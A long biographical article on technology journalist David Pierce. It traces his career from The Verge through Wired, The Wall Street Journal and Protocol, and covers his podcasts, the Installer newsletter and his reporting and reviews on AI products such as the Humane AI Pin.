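# David Pierce: technology journalist and editor-at-large at The Verge

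## From The Verge to Wired, The Wall Street Journal and Protocol, 2011 to 2022

David Pierce is an American technology journalist who reviews consumer products and explains technology companies to general readers. Since April 2022 he has been editor-at-large at The Verge, a technology news site that Vox Media launched in 2011. An editor-at-large is a senior writer or editor who works across subjects and formats instead of running one desk. Pierce also co-hosts The Vergecast, the site's main podcast, and writes Installer, a recommendations newsletter. He has covered and reviewed consumer technology for more than a decade, according to *David Pierce*, a Cascade PBS speaker biography.

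Consumer technology journalists write for people who buy and use phones, laptops, apps and online services. Their basic form is the product review, in which a journalist uses a device for some days, then tells readers how well it works and whether it is worth the money. News, advice columns and long features about the companies developed around the review. One early model was the weekly "Personal Technology" column at The Wall Street Journal, which Walt Mossberg founded in 1991 after giving up a prized job covering national security. *Q&A* (2017), a *Columbia Journalism Review* interview with Mossberg, describes how the beat later widened from consumer reviews to criticism of technology's role in daily life. Pierce worked in nearly all of these forms before 2022, including during a period at the Journal.

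### First jobs

Pierce studied American Government at the University of Virginia. In a short autobiographical note, Worth's *David Pierce*, he jokes that about a week of the subject persuaded him to start writing instead. A blog he started at the university led to a job as assistant to David Pogue, then the technology columnist of The New York Times. Pierce went on to PC Magazine as a consumer-technology analyst, and he also wrote for The Washington Post. Most of this early history comes from a staff announcement sent years later by The Wall Street Journal's technology editor and reprinted by Talking Biz News, a site covering business journalism. Such announcements are reliable on titles and duties but less so in their praise, since the person writing them has just made the hire.

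### The Verge, 2011 to 2015

Pierce joined The Verge at its start. Nilay Patel, the editor-in-chief, later called him "one of our very first hires" (Roush, 2022, *Protocol's Pierce hired by The Verge to co-host podcast*). During this first period, Pierce was a frequent guest on The Vergecast, which is slightly older than the site, and worked with Joanna Stern, a reviewer who was later his colleague again at The Wall Street Journal.

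He had two kinds of responsibility there, one of which was running the review team for a time. In Cortex's *David Pierce*, a podcast interview from October 2025, he recalled telling reviewers to treat a review as a feature story in which "the main character is a gadget". He granted that readers need to know whether a device is faster than the last one or how long its battery runs, but he did not think a list of such findings made the best kind of review. Since the reviewer has the device and the reader does not, he saw the reviewer's job as taking the reader along, and he called the result an adventure story. He was speaking a decade later and may have tidied the memory in hindsight, but it fits what he wrote soon after leaving.

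Pierce was also responsible for news, and by the end of this period he was deputy editor and led the site's day-to-day coverage, according to *Wired hires senior writer, promotes others* (Roush, 2015). While a reviewer can spend a week with one product, an editor running daily news decides many times a day which announcements matter, who should write them up and how fast.

### Wired, 2015 to 2018

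Wired announced on 22 January 2015 that it had hired Pierce as a senior writer, starting on 2 February. The editor in chief, Scott Dadich, praised him as a "refreshing" voice. Pierce was to be Wired's main voice on personal technology, writing for the magazine and the website and contributing to podcasts and video series. The job took him from managing other people's stories back to writing his own. Over three years he produced reviews and features, hosted videos and led the magazine's Gadget Lab podcast.

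His best-documented Wired piece, "iPhone Killer: The Secret History of the Apple Watch," came out at the start of April 2015, two months after he arrived and a few weeks before the watch went on sale. It drew on interviews with Kevin Lynch, who ran the project, and Alan Dye, who led the design of the watch's interface. Lynch had been chief technology officer at Adobe, where he publicly fought Steve Jobs over its Flash software. Fortune's *Three scoops from Wired's secret history of the Apple Watch* (2015) noted that when Apple hired Lynch, he did not know that he would be in charge of the watch or that it was already behind schedule.

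When Lynch arrived, Apple had only rough ideas for the watch. MacRumors' *Kevin Lynch and Alan Dye Share Behind-the-Scenes Details on Designing Apple Watch* (2015) noted that one of them reused the click wheel of the iPod, Apple's old music player. Apple had decided to make a watch before working out what it would be for. It settled on giving people relief from their phones, since a watch could pass on the few things that mattered while the phone stayed in the pocket. Dye thought this created the hardest design problem, because a watch that buzzed all day would be as irritating as the phone.

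Pierce also reported how the team tested the idea before it had a watch. According to TidBITS's summary of his account, *Behind the Scenes of the Apple Watch*, the software began as an iPhone app. A Velcro strap held the phone on the wrist, and a plug-in attachment stood in for the digital crown, the small dial on the watch's side. The team then spent more than a year on the sounds and taps before they satisfied Jony Ive, Apple's head of design.

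The feature follows the formula Pierce gave his reviewers, with a gadget as the protagonist and a plot about what it was for. Its access to Apple had a drawback. Fortune linked the article to Apple's new willingness to let senior people talk to the press, so the company had chosen both the speakers and the moment. Lynch and Dye were describing their own work when they said the watch would free people from their phones, and the idea was also a sales argument. But the article included unflattering details that an advertisement would have left out, such as the late schedule and the missing purpose.

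### The Wall Street Journal, 2018 to 2019

Pierce moved to The Wall Street Journal as a personal technology columnist in late January 2018. The staff announcement is dated only "Wednesday" and gives his start as the following Monday. Talking Biz News posted it shortly before *New York Times hires WSJ's Nicas to cover Apple* (Roush, 2018), which is dated 29 January. The announcement was therefore probably made on Wednesday 24 January, and Pierce probably started on the 29th. The Journal's editor credited him with three years at Wired, which, counted from February 2015, is consistent with this timing.

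Geoffrey Fowler, who had spent four years writing and making videos for The Wall Street Journal's Personal Technology column, left for The Washington Post in October 2017 (Roush, 2017, *WSJ's Fowler hired as Washington Post tech columnist*). The timing suggests that Pierce was his successor, though the Journal did not describe him that way. Pierce worked from San Francisco with Wilson Rothman, the personal technology editor, and again with Stern.

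Many Wall Street Journal subscribers follow business and politics closely but, unlike Wired's readers, have no particular interest in gadgets, so a technology columnist there has to explain why a product or a company's decision should matter to them. Pierce later described the job as helping people "make sense of the constantly changing technology landscape".

The Wall Street Journal's *Introducing WSJ's Instant Message Podcast* announced a weekly podcast debate among three columnists, Pierce, Stern and Christopher Mims, starting in autumn 2018. A typical episode opened with the hosts discussing the week's news, brought in a Journal reporter to explain a recent story, moved to a light segment called "Today I Learned", and closed with an interview, usually by Pierce. The episode list in The Wall Street Journal's *Instant Message* includes discussions of Facebook's planned digital currency,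 Libra, the term "consumer harm" in competition law, and new Samsung phones. For an episode on Apple's new credit card, Pierce spent the week paying for things with it.

He tended to interview people who could explain how a technology had come about or gone wrong. Kyle Wiens, chief executive of the repair company iFixit, talked about the campaign for a legal right to repair your own devices. Troy Hunt, who runs a service that tells people whether their passwords have leaked, discussed what to do if they have. Ian Morris, head of the start-up Likewise, discussed why online reviews and recommendations are broken.

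History was a recurring subject, and three consecutive episodes in the summer of 2019 dealt with it. Pierce and Mims spoke to Dan Bricklin, the creator of VisiCalc, a spreadsheet so useful that people bought Apple computers just to run it. The next week they interviewed Al Gross, a former NASA engineer who helped design the Apollo spacesuits and later used the same materials in shoes. Pierce then interviewed Marc Porat, whose company General Magic tried to build something like a smartphone in the 1990s and, according to the show, failed partly because it misjudged the internet. Pierce returned to such stories years later in *Version History*, a podcast about notable technology products. *Instant Message* was short-lived. The Wall Street Journal released the last new episode on 9 August 2019 and a repeat a week later.

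### Protocol, from 2020

Pierce next joined Protocol, a technology news start-up from Robert Allbritton, then the owner of Politico, in time for its launch on 5 February 2020. He moved sometime between August 2019, when he was still hosting the Journal's podcast, and February 2020. In December 2019, Protocol's executive editor, Tim Grieve, mentioned staff from the Journal and Wired without naming them, in a statement reproduced in *Protocol hires for more tech journalists* (Roush, 2019). *Tech site Protocol to launch on Wednesday* (Roush, 2020) identified Pierce as the site's editor at large on 4 February.

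Pierce wrote Source Code, Protocol's weekday morning guide to technology news, which went out as an email, an audio briefing and a Slack message. Washingtonian reviewed the first issue and compared its bullet points to those of the news site Axios. The issue opened with one big story that the editors had picked, followed by a list of things worth knowing. The items included that 28.6 million people had signed up for Disney+ and that Apple still paid its co-founder Steve Wozniak.

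The readership was new for Pierce. Protocol wanted to reach "decision-makers" in technology, business and government, and its founders thought rival outlets either cast technology companies as villains or wrote about gadgets, according to Digiday's *'Hug them close and punch them in the nose'*, a 2020 account that drew on more than a dozen current and former staff and others who knew the company. Pierce, who had spent his career writing about gadgets, now had to cover the same companies as employers, competitors and political forces. Grieve admitted to Digiday that it was hard to name a story of the day that would interest everyone in such a sprawling industry, and Source Code needed one every weekday.

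On 21 April 2020, 11 weeks after launch, Protocol laid off 13 people. Its staff page had listed 35 that morning, and Digiday put the loss at about half the newsroom. Management blamed the pandemic. Benton (2020), writing for Harvard's Nieman Lab, argued that this explanation was incomplete because most large media companies were using furloughs and temporary pay cuts instead, and Protocol's intended readers still had jobs and money. He also pointed out that Protocol had just postponed its obvious source of income, paid products like those Politico sold to professionals. Digiday's reporting supports his doubts, as one source told the outlet that advertising was already heading below target in January and February, before the shutdowns.

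Source Code was by then the flagship of four newsletters. Digiday reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Protocol had bought a list of email addresses and automatically signed their owners up for it, over ethical objections from the newsroom. Digiday attributed the purchase to the company, not to Pierce. Figures for the newsletter's early reach may include people who were signed up this way.

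The April layoffs also included Emily Dreyfuss, the editorial director, who had clashed with Grieve over the site's direction. Pierce later became editorial director himself, though the date of his promotion is unclear. He was again one of the people responsible for a whole publication, as he had been at The Verge, but this site's purpose was still unsettled.

Protocol recovered enough to grow. The German publisher Axel Springer bought it together with Politico in 2021, and early in 2022 its president was planning 25 new positions. But Protocol stopped publishing on 17 November that year. Axios' *Protocol, the tech-focused website from Politico, to shutter* (2022) reported that the closure would affect around 60 staff, and quoted a memo in which Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, wrote that running Protocol as a separate brand no longer made sense. According to a CNN report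 carried by the local station KRDO, the site was going to miss its revenue goals by a wide margin again, and people close to the company blamed a weak market for technology advertising as well as the usual problems of a start-up. PR Newswire's *Media Insider* (2022) noted that Source Code, the newsletter Pierce had launched, would continue for several more weeks.

Pierce had left seven months earlier, while Protocol was still hiring. Roush (2022), in *Protocol editorial director Pierce is departing*, reported his departure on 1 April 2022 and quoted his farewell on Twitter, where Pierce wrote that he "could not be more proud of the thing we've built". He returned to The Verge later that month.

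## The return to The Verge: podcasts and the Installer newsletter

The Verge announced on 14 April 2022 that Pierce was returning, seven years after he left for Wired. He started on 18 April and appeared on The Vergecast on 22 April. In a statement that Roush reprinted, Patel said he wanted Pierce back because Pierce had helped lay the site's foundations in 2011 and because he expected him to bring "a burst of energy" to The Vergecast, which Patel was about to expand with more episodes, special series and guests. Pierce would also write and report on consumer technology and the large companies behind it.

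The podcast turned out to be the main reason. Pierce told Cortex that when he asked his new colleagues what they most needed from him, they all said the podcast. Until then he had been a writer who sometimes appeared on podcasts, but by October 2025 he thought of himself as a podcaster who sometimes writes, and said he was still getting used to it.

The Verge has specialists for phones, laptops and wearables, so as editor-at-large Pierce tends to review products outside their beats, such as the first gadgets built around AI. He works with a different editor for each kind of story. When news breaks, he joins the argument in the newsroom's Slack over who should write the story and what the headline should be, then often leaves the writing to someone who knows the subject better.

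### The Vergecast

In June 2022, two months after Pierce's return, The Verge announced that the show would go from one episode a week to two. Patel, Pierce and their colleague Alex Cranz would keep the Friday discussion of the week's news. Pierce would host a new Wednesday episode alone, with reporters from around the newsroom as guests. Cranz is no longer a regular host, and the second episode later moved to Tuesday, but Pierce still does one kind of episode with Patel and another without him.

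The Friday show is long and loose. The 20 November 2026 episode ran for an hour and 41 minutes. According to The Verge's episode notes, Patel and Pierce started with a week of outages at banks, airlines and Microsoft, and asked whether the outages were worrying when taken together, even though their causes were fairly dull. They then discussed the troubles of the chipmaker Nvidia and finished with shorter items, including a regular segment about the head of the US communications regulator called "Brendan Carr is a Dummy", a title fairly typical of the show's tone.

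For years, the hosts prepared for Friday episodes with only a list of links, which Pierce put in a document on Thursday morning and both hosts read before recording. They once tried a Monday planning meeting but soon gave it up because they couldn't predict Thursday's news. In the *Cortex* interview, Pierce called this minimal preparation nuts and said it worked only because he and Patel understood each other so well. A new senior producer, Travis Larchuk, had recently started adding background reading and introductions to each segment, and the running notes had grown about fivefold in three months.

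Four people made most of the show at that point. The other two were Erick Gomez, the audio engineer, and Brandon Kieffer, the editor. The Webby Awards' *The Vergecast* (2026) lists their full names and titles in its credits. The team planned episodes in a shared spreadsheet, which was nobody's favourite tool but everyone could use. People had asked Pierce why he did not go independent, as many well-known technology writers have, and he said he would be much worse at all of it without the team.

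The Vergecast began publishing five episodes a week on 1 June 2026. According to AIToolly's *The Vergecast Transitions to Daily Schedule* (2026), an automated news digest, The Verge wanted room for in-depth gadget reviews, product rankings and experiments it called "podcasts-within-podcasts". The launch featured Casey Neistat, an online video maker, on how to publish consistently. The digest is weak evidence of The Verge's motives, but the episodes since then fit its description. On 12 November, Jen Tuohy of The Verge reviewed Apple's HomeView, a controller for household devices, on the show. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned, so Pierce and Patel preceded the review with what The Verge called an emergency podcast within a podcast.

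In The Verge's current description of the show, Pierce and Patel still share Fridays, and Pierce leads staff from around the newsroom from Monday to Thursday. The guests often come from outside too. In the week to 25 November they were:

| Day | Guest | Subject | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 19 | Stephen Totilo, games journalist | The games business after Grand Theft Auto VI | 43 |
| Monday 23 | Mike Schur, television writer | Why first episodes matter more than ever | 43 |
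| Tuesday 24 | Hayden Field of The Verge | The return of Nvidia's chief executive | 36 |
| Wednesday 25 | Molly White, writer and researcher | Election spending by the AI and crypto industries | 38 |

That comes to 160 minutes. The Verge's Tuesday episodes from 21 April to 5 May, before the change, lasted 71 to 84 minutes. Pierce's part of the week has therefore roughly doubled in length, and he now has four subjects to prepare. Some days are simpler. On 11 November, for example, he answered questions that listeners had phoned or emailed in, including one about why Apple had been launching so many products.

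Pierce also does longer interviews with people who make things, much as he did at The Wall Street Journal. In *Why your favorite creator is building an app*, a Vergecast episode released on 19 October 2026, he asked Stephen Robles why Robles had started writing software for himself and his audience, and what he thought he owed its users.

Some listeners send Pierce screenshots from their podcast apps showing that they spent 110 hours with The Vergecast in a year. He told *Cortex* that he had spent that much time with almost nobody. A reader might spend 15 minutes on an article, while a listener might play the podcast on the dog walk every morning, and he thinks the listener really does get to know him. He and Patel are close friends, and he accepts that many people tune in to hear them enjoy each other's company. But he does not think that is enough, because hosts who rely on it repeat themselves,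 and he has stopped listening to shows for that reason. His model was *Reply All*, a podcast about the internet that sounded like two friends teasing each other but was very tightly produced.

Newcomers are harder to please because Pierce can't define every term without boring longtime listeners, some of whom have listened for 14 years and catch jokes that are eight years old. Without those definitions, somebody who finds the show on YouTube is lost. Pierce told *Cortex* he had no answer to this. The weekday episodes may help a little, since most of them cover one subject in about 40 minutes.

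The show won the 2026 Webby People's Voice award for technology podcasts. The public chooses the winner by online vote, so the award is good evidence that the show's audience is loyal, but not that it is large.

Knapp (2026) reported on 18 June, in *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch*, that Penske Media Corporation, which publishes Rolling Stone and Variety, was taking over The Verge and several other sites. Penske put The Verge into a new subsidiary called PMX. Patel was still editor-in-chief in September, according to *Why The Verge's Patel is ranting on his podcast* (Roush, 2026). Pierce was still hosting in late November.

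### Installer

Pierce told *Cortex* that he started the Installer newsletter because he had kept looking for a weekly list of cool things to try and never found one. He also admitted that it turned playing with new apps all day into work. The first issue came out on Saturday 12 August 2023. The Verge announced it as a guide to things to download, watch, read, listen to and explore.

In the first issue of Installer, Pierce put the word "link" in brackets after the name of anything he recommended, while ordinary links to background reading stayed in the text. Joshua Benton emailed him to ask why. Pierce replied that email programs often garble the look of links, and that many newsletters contain so many that readers cannot tell which one matters, according to Nieman Lab's *In The Verge's new newsletter, there are links and there are links* (2023). He wanted the main link to be unmistakable.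 Readers disliked the brackets, partly because they made the newsletter less accessible, and he dropped them in the second issue. He wrote in The Verge's *Installer* (2023) that he would put the most important link in bold from then on.

Issues open with a greeting and a list of what Pierce has been up to. In issue 138, *The OG reading app just got a big update* (The Verge, August 2026), he had been reading about microwave sounds, testing a mechanical keyboard and digging into the history of the first chatbot. The main part is the week's recommendations. A guest often shows their phone's home screen and talks about their favourite things. Pierce asked Marina Galperina, The Verge's new senior tech editor, to do this for issue 77. Readers also send in picks. In an August issue (The Verge, 2025), one reader urged the others to watch the horror film *Barbarian* before it left Netflix at the end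 of the month. The last section, "Signing off", is a short personal note.

To find material, Pierce reads other people's link collections, including those of the bloggers Jason Kottke, Andy Baio and John Gruber. He checks calendars of new television once a week and follows about ten Reddit forums in a combined feed. Colleagues post links in Slack, and friends text him suggestions. Developers also invite him to test unfinished apps, and he suspects he is in more of these trials than anyone else. When something interests him, he uses a shortcut on his phone to add it to a running list.

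Pierce chooses what to include in the newsletter according to his own taste. Independent developers write to him about apps they have spent two years on and cannot get anyone to notice. He would like to help them all but mostly does not, because he does not want the newsletter to become a page of classified ads. He also tries things he would not have picked for himself. Readers' emails introduced him to a lot of anime and manga, and he watched the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters* out of a sense of duty and loved it.

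Pierce leaves things he does not like out of Installer. When his colleague Jay Peters took over for the summer of 2025, Pierce's main advice was to remember that "it is okay to like things". He thinks technology journalists already spend plenty of time on what is bad, and he has other places to criticize things himself. When readers sometimes complain about the privacy policy of an app he has recommended, he takes the complaint seriously, but concludes that he should have left the app out rather than added a warning.

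This makes Installer pleasant to read but limits its usefulness, because when an app is missing, readers cannot tell whether Pierce tried it and disliked it or never came across it. The Verge also disclosed in a notice on issue 123, *The new show making fun of tech bros* (Pierce, 2026), that Vox Media might earn a commission on purchases through the site's links. Pierce's refusal to plug things on request offers some protection against commercial influence, though readers have to take his word for it.

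He judges an issue by whether people click. He told *Cortex* that a very high share do, but gave no number. App makers sometimes see a sudden jump in downloads that they cannot explain, because most traffic-measuring tools do not record the source of clicks from an email. He says "you" a lot in the newsletter and keeps paragraphs shorter than in a Verge feature, because he thinks an email should read as if one person had written it to another.

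By issue 138, Pierce had been writing Installer for three years with few gaps. A fan has built an unofficial Installer Archive with about 3,000 recommendations, or more than 20 per issue.

### Version History

The Verge announced the podcast *Version History* on 21 September 2025 and launched it that autumn. *The Verge launches a nostalgic new tech show* (Tani, 2025) described it as the site's first podcast designed mainly for video, part of a wider push into video at Vox Media. In each episode, Pierce and his guests work out what happened to one product from the past and why. The first subjects included the hoverboard, the video game *Guitar Hero* and Vine, a short-video app that predated TikTok.

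In the announcement, Pierce argued that people have had the same ideas about the future for decades. He thinks an idea's success often depends as much on timing, culture, business and regulation as on the design or the processor. He had been collecting evidence for this since at least 2019, when he interviewed the head of General Magic for the Journal's podcast.

He openly borrowed the method from podcasts he liked. *The Rest Is History*, in which two historians discuss the past, gave him the idea of hosts who do all the reading and then talk from notes. He cannot stand hosts who read from a script while pretending to chat. He took the idea of a fixed order of segments, with room for the conversation to wander, from *The Rewatchables*, a show about films. Podcasts in which actors rewatch their old sitcoms gave him the idea of using the hosts' own memories. Pierce and his colleagues had reviewed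 many of these products when they were new, and knew some of the people who made them.

The episode on Aibo, Sony's robot dog, opened a new season on 15 November 2026. Pierce's guests were Tuohy, who had reviewed the HomeView three days earlier, and Victoria Song, another Verge reporter. Their account began in the early 1990s, when Sony was at the top of the electronics business and looking for another hit. In an hour and a quarter, they traced the dog's history from the first idea to worldwide fame, then looked for its influence on today's home robots.

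Pierce wanted episodes that would stay relevant. He told *Cortex* that most of a four-year-old Vergecast episode is nonsense to a new listener, but somebody who once owned a robot dog can start with the robot dog episode at any time. He also thought it was nearly impossible to launch a podcast from nothing without already being famous, so The Verge released the first eight episodes to existing Vergecast subscribers.

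## How AI became a main beat

AI was part of consumer technology long before it became a separate beat. Apple put the voice assistant Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, a few weeks before The Verge opened, and phone reviewers then also had to judge how well it answered spoken questions. But the assistant was one feature among many, and in autumn 2022 Pierce was still writing about other things. That October, the eight items on Pierce's author page at The Verge included Meta's headsets, Apple's plans for televised sport and a documentary about the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. At the end of November, around the time OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, Pierce was recommending a story about who invented the thumb drive and another about journalists playing a board game over Slack.

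### After ChatGPT

By late March 2023, Pierce was posting about ChatGPT. OpenAI had just launched plugins, which connected the chatbot to other companies' services, and Pierce asked whether this was its "App Store moment". He reminded readers "how early and unproven all this AI stuff still is", but also told them not to underestimate how big it was becoming. That week's Vergecast was mostly about a congressional hearing on TikTok, though the hosts also discussed Google's chatbot Bard and whether text boxes were the future of the internet.

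Technology companies then added AI to the products Pierce already covered. In December 2023, for example, Google announced Gemini, a large language model. Such a model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce language of its own. According to The Verge's *Google launches Gemini, the AI model it hopes will take down GPT-4* (2023), a small version ran on the Pixel 8 Pro phone and a larger one powered Bard. Google also planned to add Gemini to its search engine and Chrome browser. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company could improve one underlying technology and immediately see the benefit across its products.

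The same report described Google as "clearly and embarrassingly caught off guard" by ChatGPT. Two years later, OpenAI was under pressure. In the December 2025 Vergecast episode *It's code red for ChatGPT*, Pierce and Patel discussed why OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared an internal emergency to focus the company on its chatbot. In the January 2026 episode *Siri is a Gemini*, they covered Apple's decision to use Google's model for Siri.

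### Robots.txt and the AI crawlers

Language models learn from text, much of it from other people's websites. In a February 2024 feature, *The text file that runs the internet*, Pierce looked at who gets to copy that text. Website owners use the file, robots.txt, to tell crawlers what they may collect. A crawler is a program that downloads web pages and follows their links to more pages, copying as much of the web as it can.

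Each entry in robots.txt names a crawler and lists the parts of the site that are closed to it. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, came up with the system in 1994 with other developers and web administrators. At the time, a few careless crawlers could overwhelm a small site and run up its owner's phone bill. Crawler makers agreed to obey the file although nothing obliged them to, an arrangement Pierce called a "handshake deal".

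In his account, the deal lasted because both sides gained from it. Google copied a site's pages and sent it visitors in return. Tony Stubblebine, chief executive of the publishing platform Medium, was happy with that trade but said AI companies gave Medium "literally zero" for the text they took. Many publishers evidently agreed, since Ben Welsh, an editor at Reuters, found that 606 of 1,156 had blocked OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot.

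Pierce noticed that being open about its crawling had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. In an Originality.AI survey of the top 1,000 websites, 306 blocked OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, but only 85 blocked Google-Extended, the name Google uses for AI training, and 28 blocked the crawler of Anthropic, a rival AI company. OpenAI had published instructions for blocking GPTBot and designed it to identify itself, and site owners can do little about a crawler that hides. But OpenAI took these steps only after training the models that made it powerful.

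Blocking AI crawlers also carried a risk for publishers. Some crawlers, such as Microsoft's Bingbot, collect pages for both search and AI, so a site that blocks them may disappear from search results. Pierce warned that if AI replaces ordinary search, blocking its crawlers could be "a short-term win but a long-term disaster".

The feature is more convincing about the breakdown of this bargain than about AI companies breaking rules. Its subheading refers to "unscrupulous AI companies", and Pierce showed that an AI company could ignore robots.txt with little fear of punishment. But the only organisation he named as ignoring it was the Internet Archive, a non-profit that preserves old web pages. The Archive had announced in 2017 that robots.txt files written for search engines did not suit its purposes.

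By October 2024 the Australian university UTS (2024) was describing a "raging battle" over the file. Publishers had told Pierce they wanted finer controls than a plain yes or no, and some are now available. The 3 June headlines in Daily Tech News Show's *Microsoft's new Android for AI Agents* (2026) included Google letting websites opt out of AI search results and a UK regulator imposing new publishing rules on Google Search. If sites can opt out and keep their ordinary listings, they no longer have to accept being in AI results to appear in Google Search. The opt-out does not cover other companies' crawlers.

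The argument has also spread from training to shopping. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user, can visit a shop's website for a customer, who may never see the site. When Amazon clashed with the AI search company Perplexity over these agents, Pierce and Patel discussed on The Vergecast how companies would resist becoming "dumb databases" for somebody else's agent. By November 2026, the show's reading list included a report that Amazon was talking to all the AI agent companies.

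### AI search against Google

In March 2024, a month after the robots.txt feature, Pierce tested the common prediction that AI would replace Google. He thought the prediction treated Google too much as a research tool, when far more people use it to find their email or Walmart's website. For *Here's why AI search engines really can't kill Google* (2024), he typed searches from a list of the most common Google queries, compiled by the search-data company Ahrefs, into several AI tools, including Perplexity, You.com, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's experimental AI search.

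Nearly all the top searches were names of websites that people wanted to visit, and Google easily beat the AI tools at these. An AI tool might take ten seconds to write three paragraphs about Home Depot when Pierce only wanted a link. Some tools did not link to Amazon when he searched for it.

Searches for a single fact had mixed results. You.com and Perplexity often gave Pierce old sports scores. Perplexity also gave contradictory answers about the number of weeks in a year, so he had to check elsewhere. But the AI tools were much better than Google at retrieving simple facts from pages cluttered with advertising, such as which keys take a screenshot on a Mac. They also did well on open-ended questions. Copilot explained the medical origins of the chainsaw and added eight useful links, while with Google he had to put the story together himself.

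The most-searched question was "what to watch". Google showed rows of film and television posters, and Copilot listed five popular movies. Pierce concluded that AI was the right idea for this question but a chatbot was the wrong interface. Search engines had become "miniature operating systems", with built-in calculators, converters and flight pickers, and he thought the AI tools were too slow to compete.

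Using real searches kept Pierce from picking questions that suited his argument, but it also favoured Google. The most common Google searches are the ones people already take to Google, so the list could not show what they might ask if they were used to a chatbot.

Pierce ended by asking whether Google could reinvent its results page before the AI companies turned their chatbots into fuller products. Google started quickly, launching AI Overviews in May 2024 to put AI-written summaries at the top of the results, according to *Answer engines redefine search* in Communications of the ACM. It has since introduced a bigger search bar for longer questions, and WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* still calls it the world's most popular search engine. Pierce's headline has therefore held up, but his comparison is out of date because Google Search is now an AI search engine itself.

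Pierce mentioned only in passing that direct answers threatened the websites they came from, which has since become a central complaint. People who get a full answer have much less reason to visit the source, so the exchange he described in the robots.txt feature, in which websites offer their pages in return for visitors, breaks down at Google too.

### Counting the AI items

Pierce's author page at The Verge lists his latest articles, short posts and podcast episodes. Copies of the page from five dates give a rough measure of how much of his output was about AI. The copies from December 2025 and June 2026 show the later part of the change.

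| Date of page | Items shown | Mainly about AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 8 | 0 |
| Around the start of December 2022 | 6 | 0 |
| Late March 2023 | 7 | 1 |
| December 2025 | 6 | 2 |
| Early June 2026 | 6 | 4 |

The four AI items in June 2026 were two podcast episodes on Microsoft and Nvidia, an article on Google's agent Gemini Spark, and a post about Dreambeans, a Google app that turns a user's personal data into short illustrated "stories". The other two items were about a sports event that allows doping and ways to use your phone less.

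The shift toward AI is clear, but 33 items are too few to give a reliable percentage, and a two-sentence post counts as much as a long feature. Each page covers a short period, so one event can dominate it. Meta's headset conference accounted for several items in October 2022, and the June 2026 page fell during developer conference season, when that year's conferences were largely about AI. The sample also has nothing from 2024, when Pierce published both the robots.txt feature and the search test, so it cannot show when the change happened.

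The Vergecast podcast, which gives a slightly larger sample, released 11 episodes from 12 to 25 November 2026. Five dealt substantially with AI companies or AI politics. Four of those five covered the resignation and return of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, so this count also depends heavily on one story. AI has become a main beat for Pierce, but it hasn't replaced his other subjects. The remaining six episodes included two on Grand Theft Auto VI and one on e-readers.

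### AI companies on The Vergecast

Many of these episodes focus more on what the companies are trying to do than on whether a product works. In early June 2026, Pierce and his colleague Tom Warren discussed Microsoft's new assistant, Scout, and Solara, its concept for an operating system built around agents. Pierce wrote that Microsoft's commitment to AI was hardly news, since its Copilot assistant had been everywhere for a while. He wanted to know whether the company could keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

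Another episode that week was about the RTX Spark, a chip Nvidia hoped would power a new generation of AI computers. Sean Hollister of The Verge explained why Nvidia was taking on Apple, Intel and AMD, and discussed whether it could reinvent the personal computer without charging a fortune. At the end of the week, in *This is your laptop… on AI*, Pierce asked of the whole idea, "Does anyone actually want this?" He and Patel wondered whether people needed a new kind of laptop or just a more powerful one. Nvidia's strategy depends on people wanting the new kind.

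OpenAI gets similar treatment. In the "code red" episode, the hosts asked whether the technology behind its products was the right one to keep building on. In spring 2026 they covered the company's leadership and legal troubles in episodes such as *Fear and loathing at OpenAI* and *Musk and Altman go to court*. The Vergecast's *What an AI-designed car looks like* compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, discussed Pentagon deals that left Anthropic out, and took a listener's question about AI layoffs. Much of this coverage is closer to Pierce's work at Protocol than to his gadget reviews.

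Pierce plays down how different AI is from other software. In July 2026 he was the first guest in a series on working with AI by Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer. In Platformer's *The man who tried 200 to-do apps has some advice about AI*, he suggested replacing the word "AI" with "software" whenever a story about it seems frightening. "It's just software, and that's OK," he said. He was advising people worried about their jobs, not explaining his own career, but the same idea would make covering AI an extension of his work on apps. That fits only part of his AI coverage, which also includes an episode on the industry's election spending.

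He also told Newton that everyone had decided work was about to be transformed, but that "none of it has changed yet". He was talking mainly about how ordinary people organise their work and lives. In other kinds of work, the effects were already clear by November, when he and Patel discussed the rush to fix software flaws that AI had found. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could not say when the rush would end.

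## How Pierce tests and judges AI products

Pierce reports on AI companies and also tests their products. In April 2024 he reviewed the Humane AI Pin, a screenless, voice-controlled computer worn on the chest, and told readers not to buy it because it mostly failed. In June 2026 he tried Gemini Spark, Google's always-on AI agent, and was troubled by how well it worked.

### The Humane AI Pin

Former Apple employees Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno founded Humane and pitched the pin as an alternative to the smartphone. A magnet held it to the wearer's clothes. The wearer pressed a touchpad and spoke, and an AI assistant tried to answer the question, place the call or send the text. A small projector could also display green text on the wearer's palm. The pin could not use the wearer's existing phone number. It cost $699 plus $24 a month, or $987 for the first year.

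Pierce based his *Humane AI Pin review* on just under two weeks of use. He wanted to know whether a device like this was worth having at all, and whether anyone should buy this one. He was hopeful about the idea but could not think of anyone he would recommend the pin to.

Pierce estimated that half the calls he tried to make with Humane's pin never went through, and that half the calls he received went to voicemail without ringing. Overall, he estimated that the pin failed three or four times for each success, and he trusted it only to tell the time. It was slow even when it worked, because nearly every request had to pass through Humane's servers. He might wait ten seconds to save a short note and then get an error message.

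He also tested the features that Humane promoted most. The pin was supposed to recognise languages and translate between them automatically. Pierce spent an hour in The Verge's studio with Victoria Song, who speaks Japanese and Korean, and the pin repeated Song's words instead of translating them. His favourite feature let him stand outside a restaurant and ask whether it had good reviews. At its best, the pin took a photo, identified the restaurant and looked up the reviews faster than he could have on a phone. Far more often it failed, once when he was standing four feet from a huge Joe & The Juice sign.

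Humane meant people to use the pin only briefly at a time, and Pierce took that into account. Heavy testing drained the internal battery and two spares within hours, and the pin often shut down to cool off. On his lightest days, with a few calls and texts and half an hour of music, the pin rarely overheated but still ran out of power well before the day ended.

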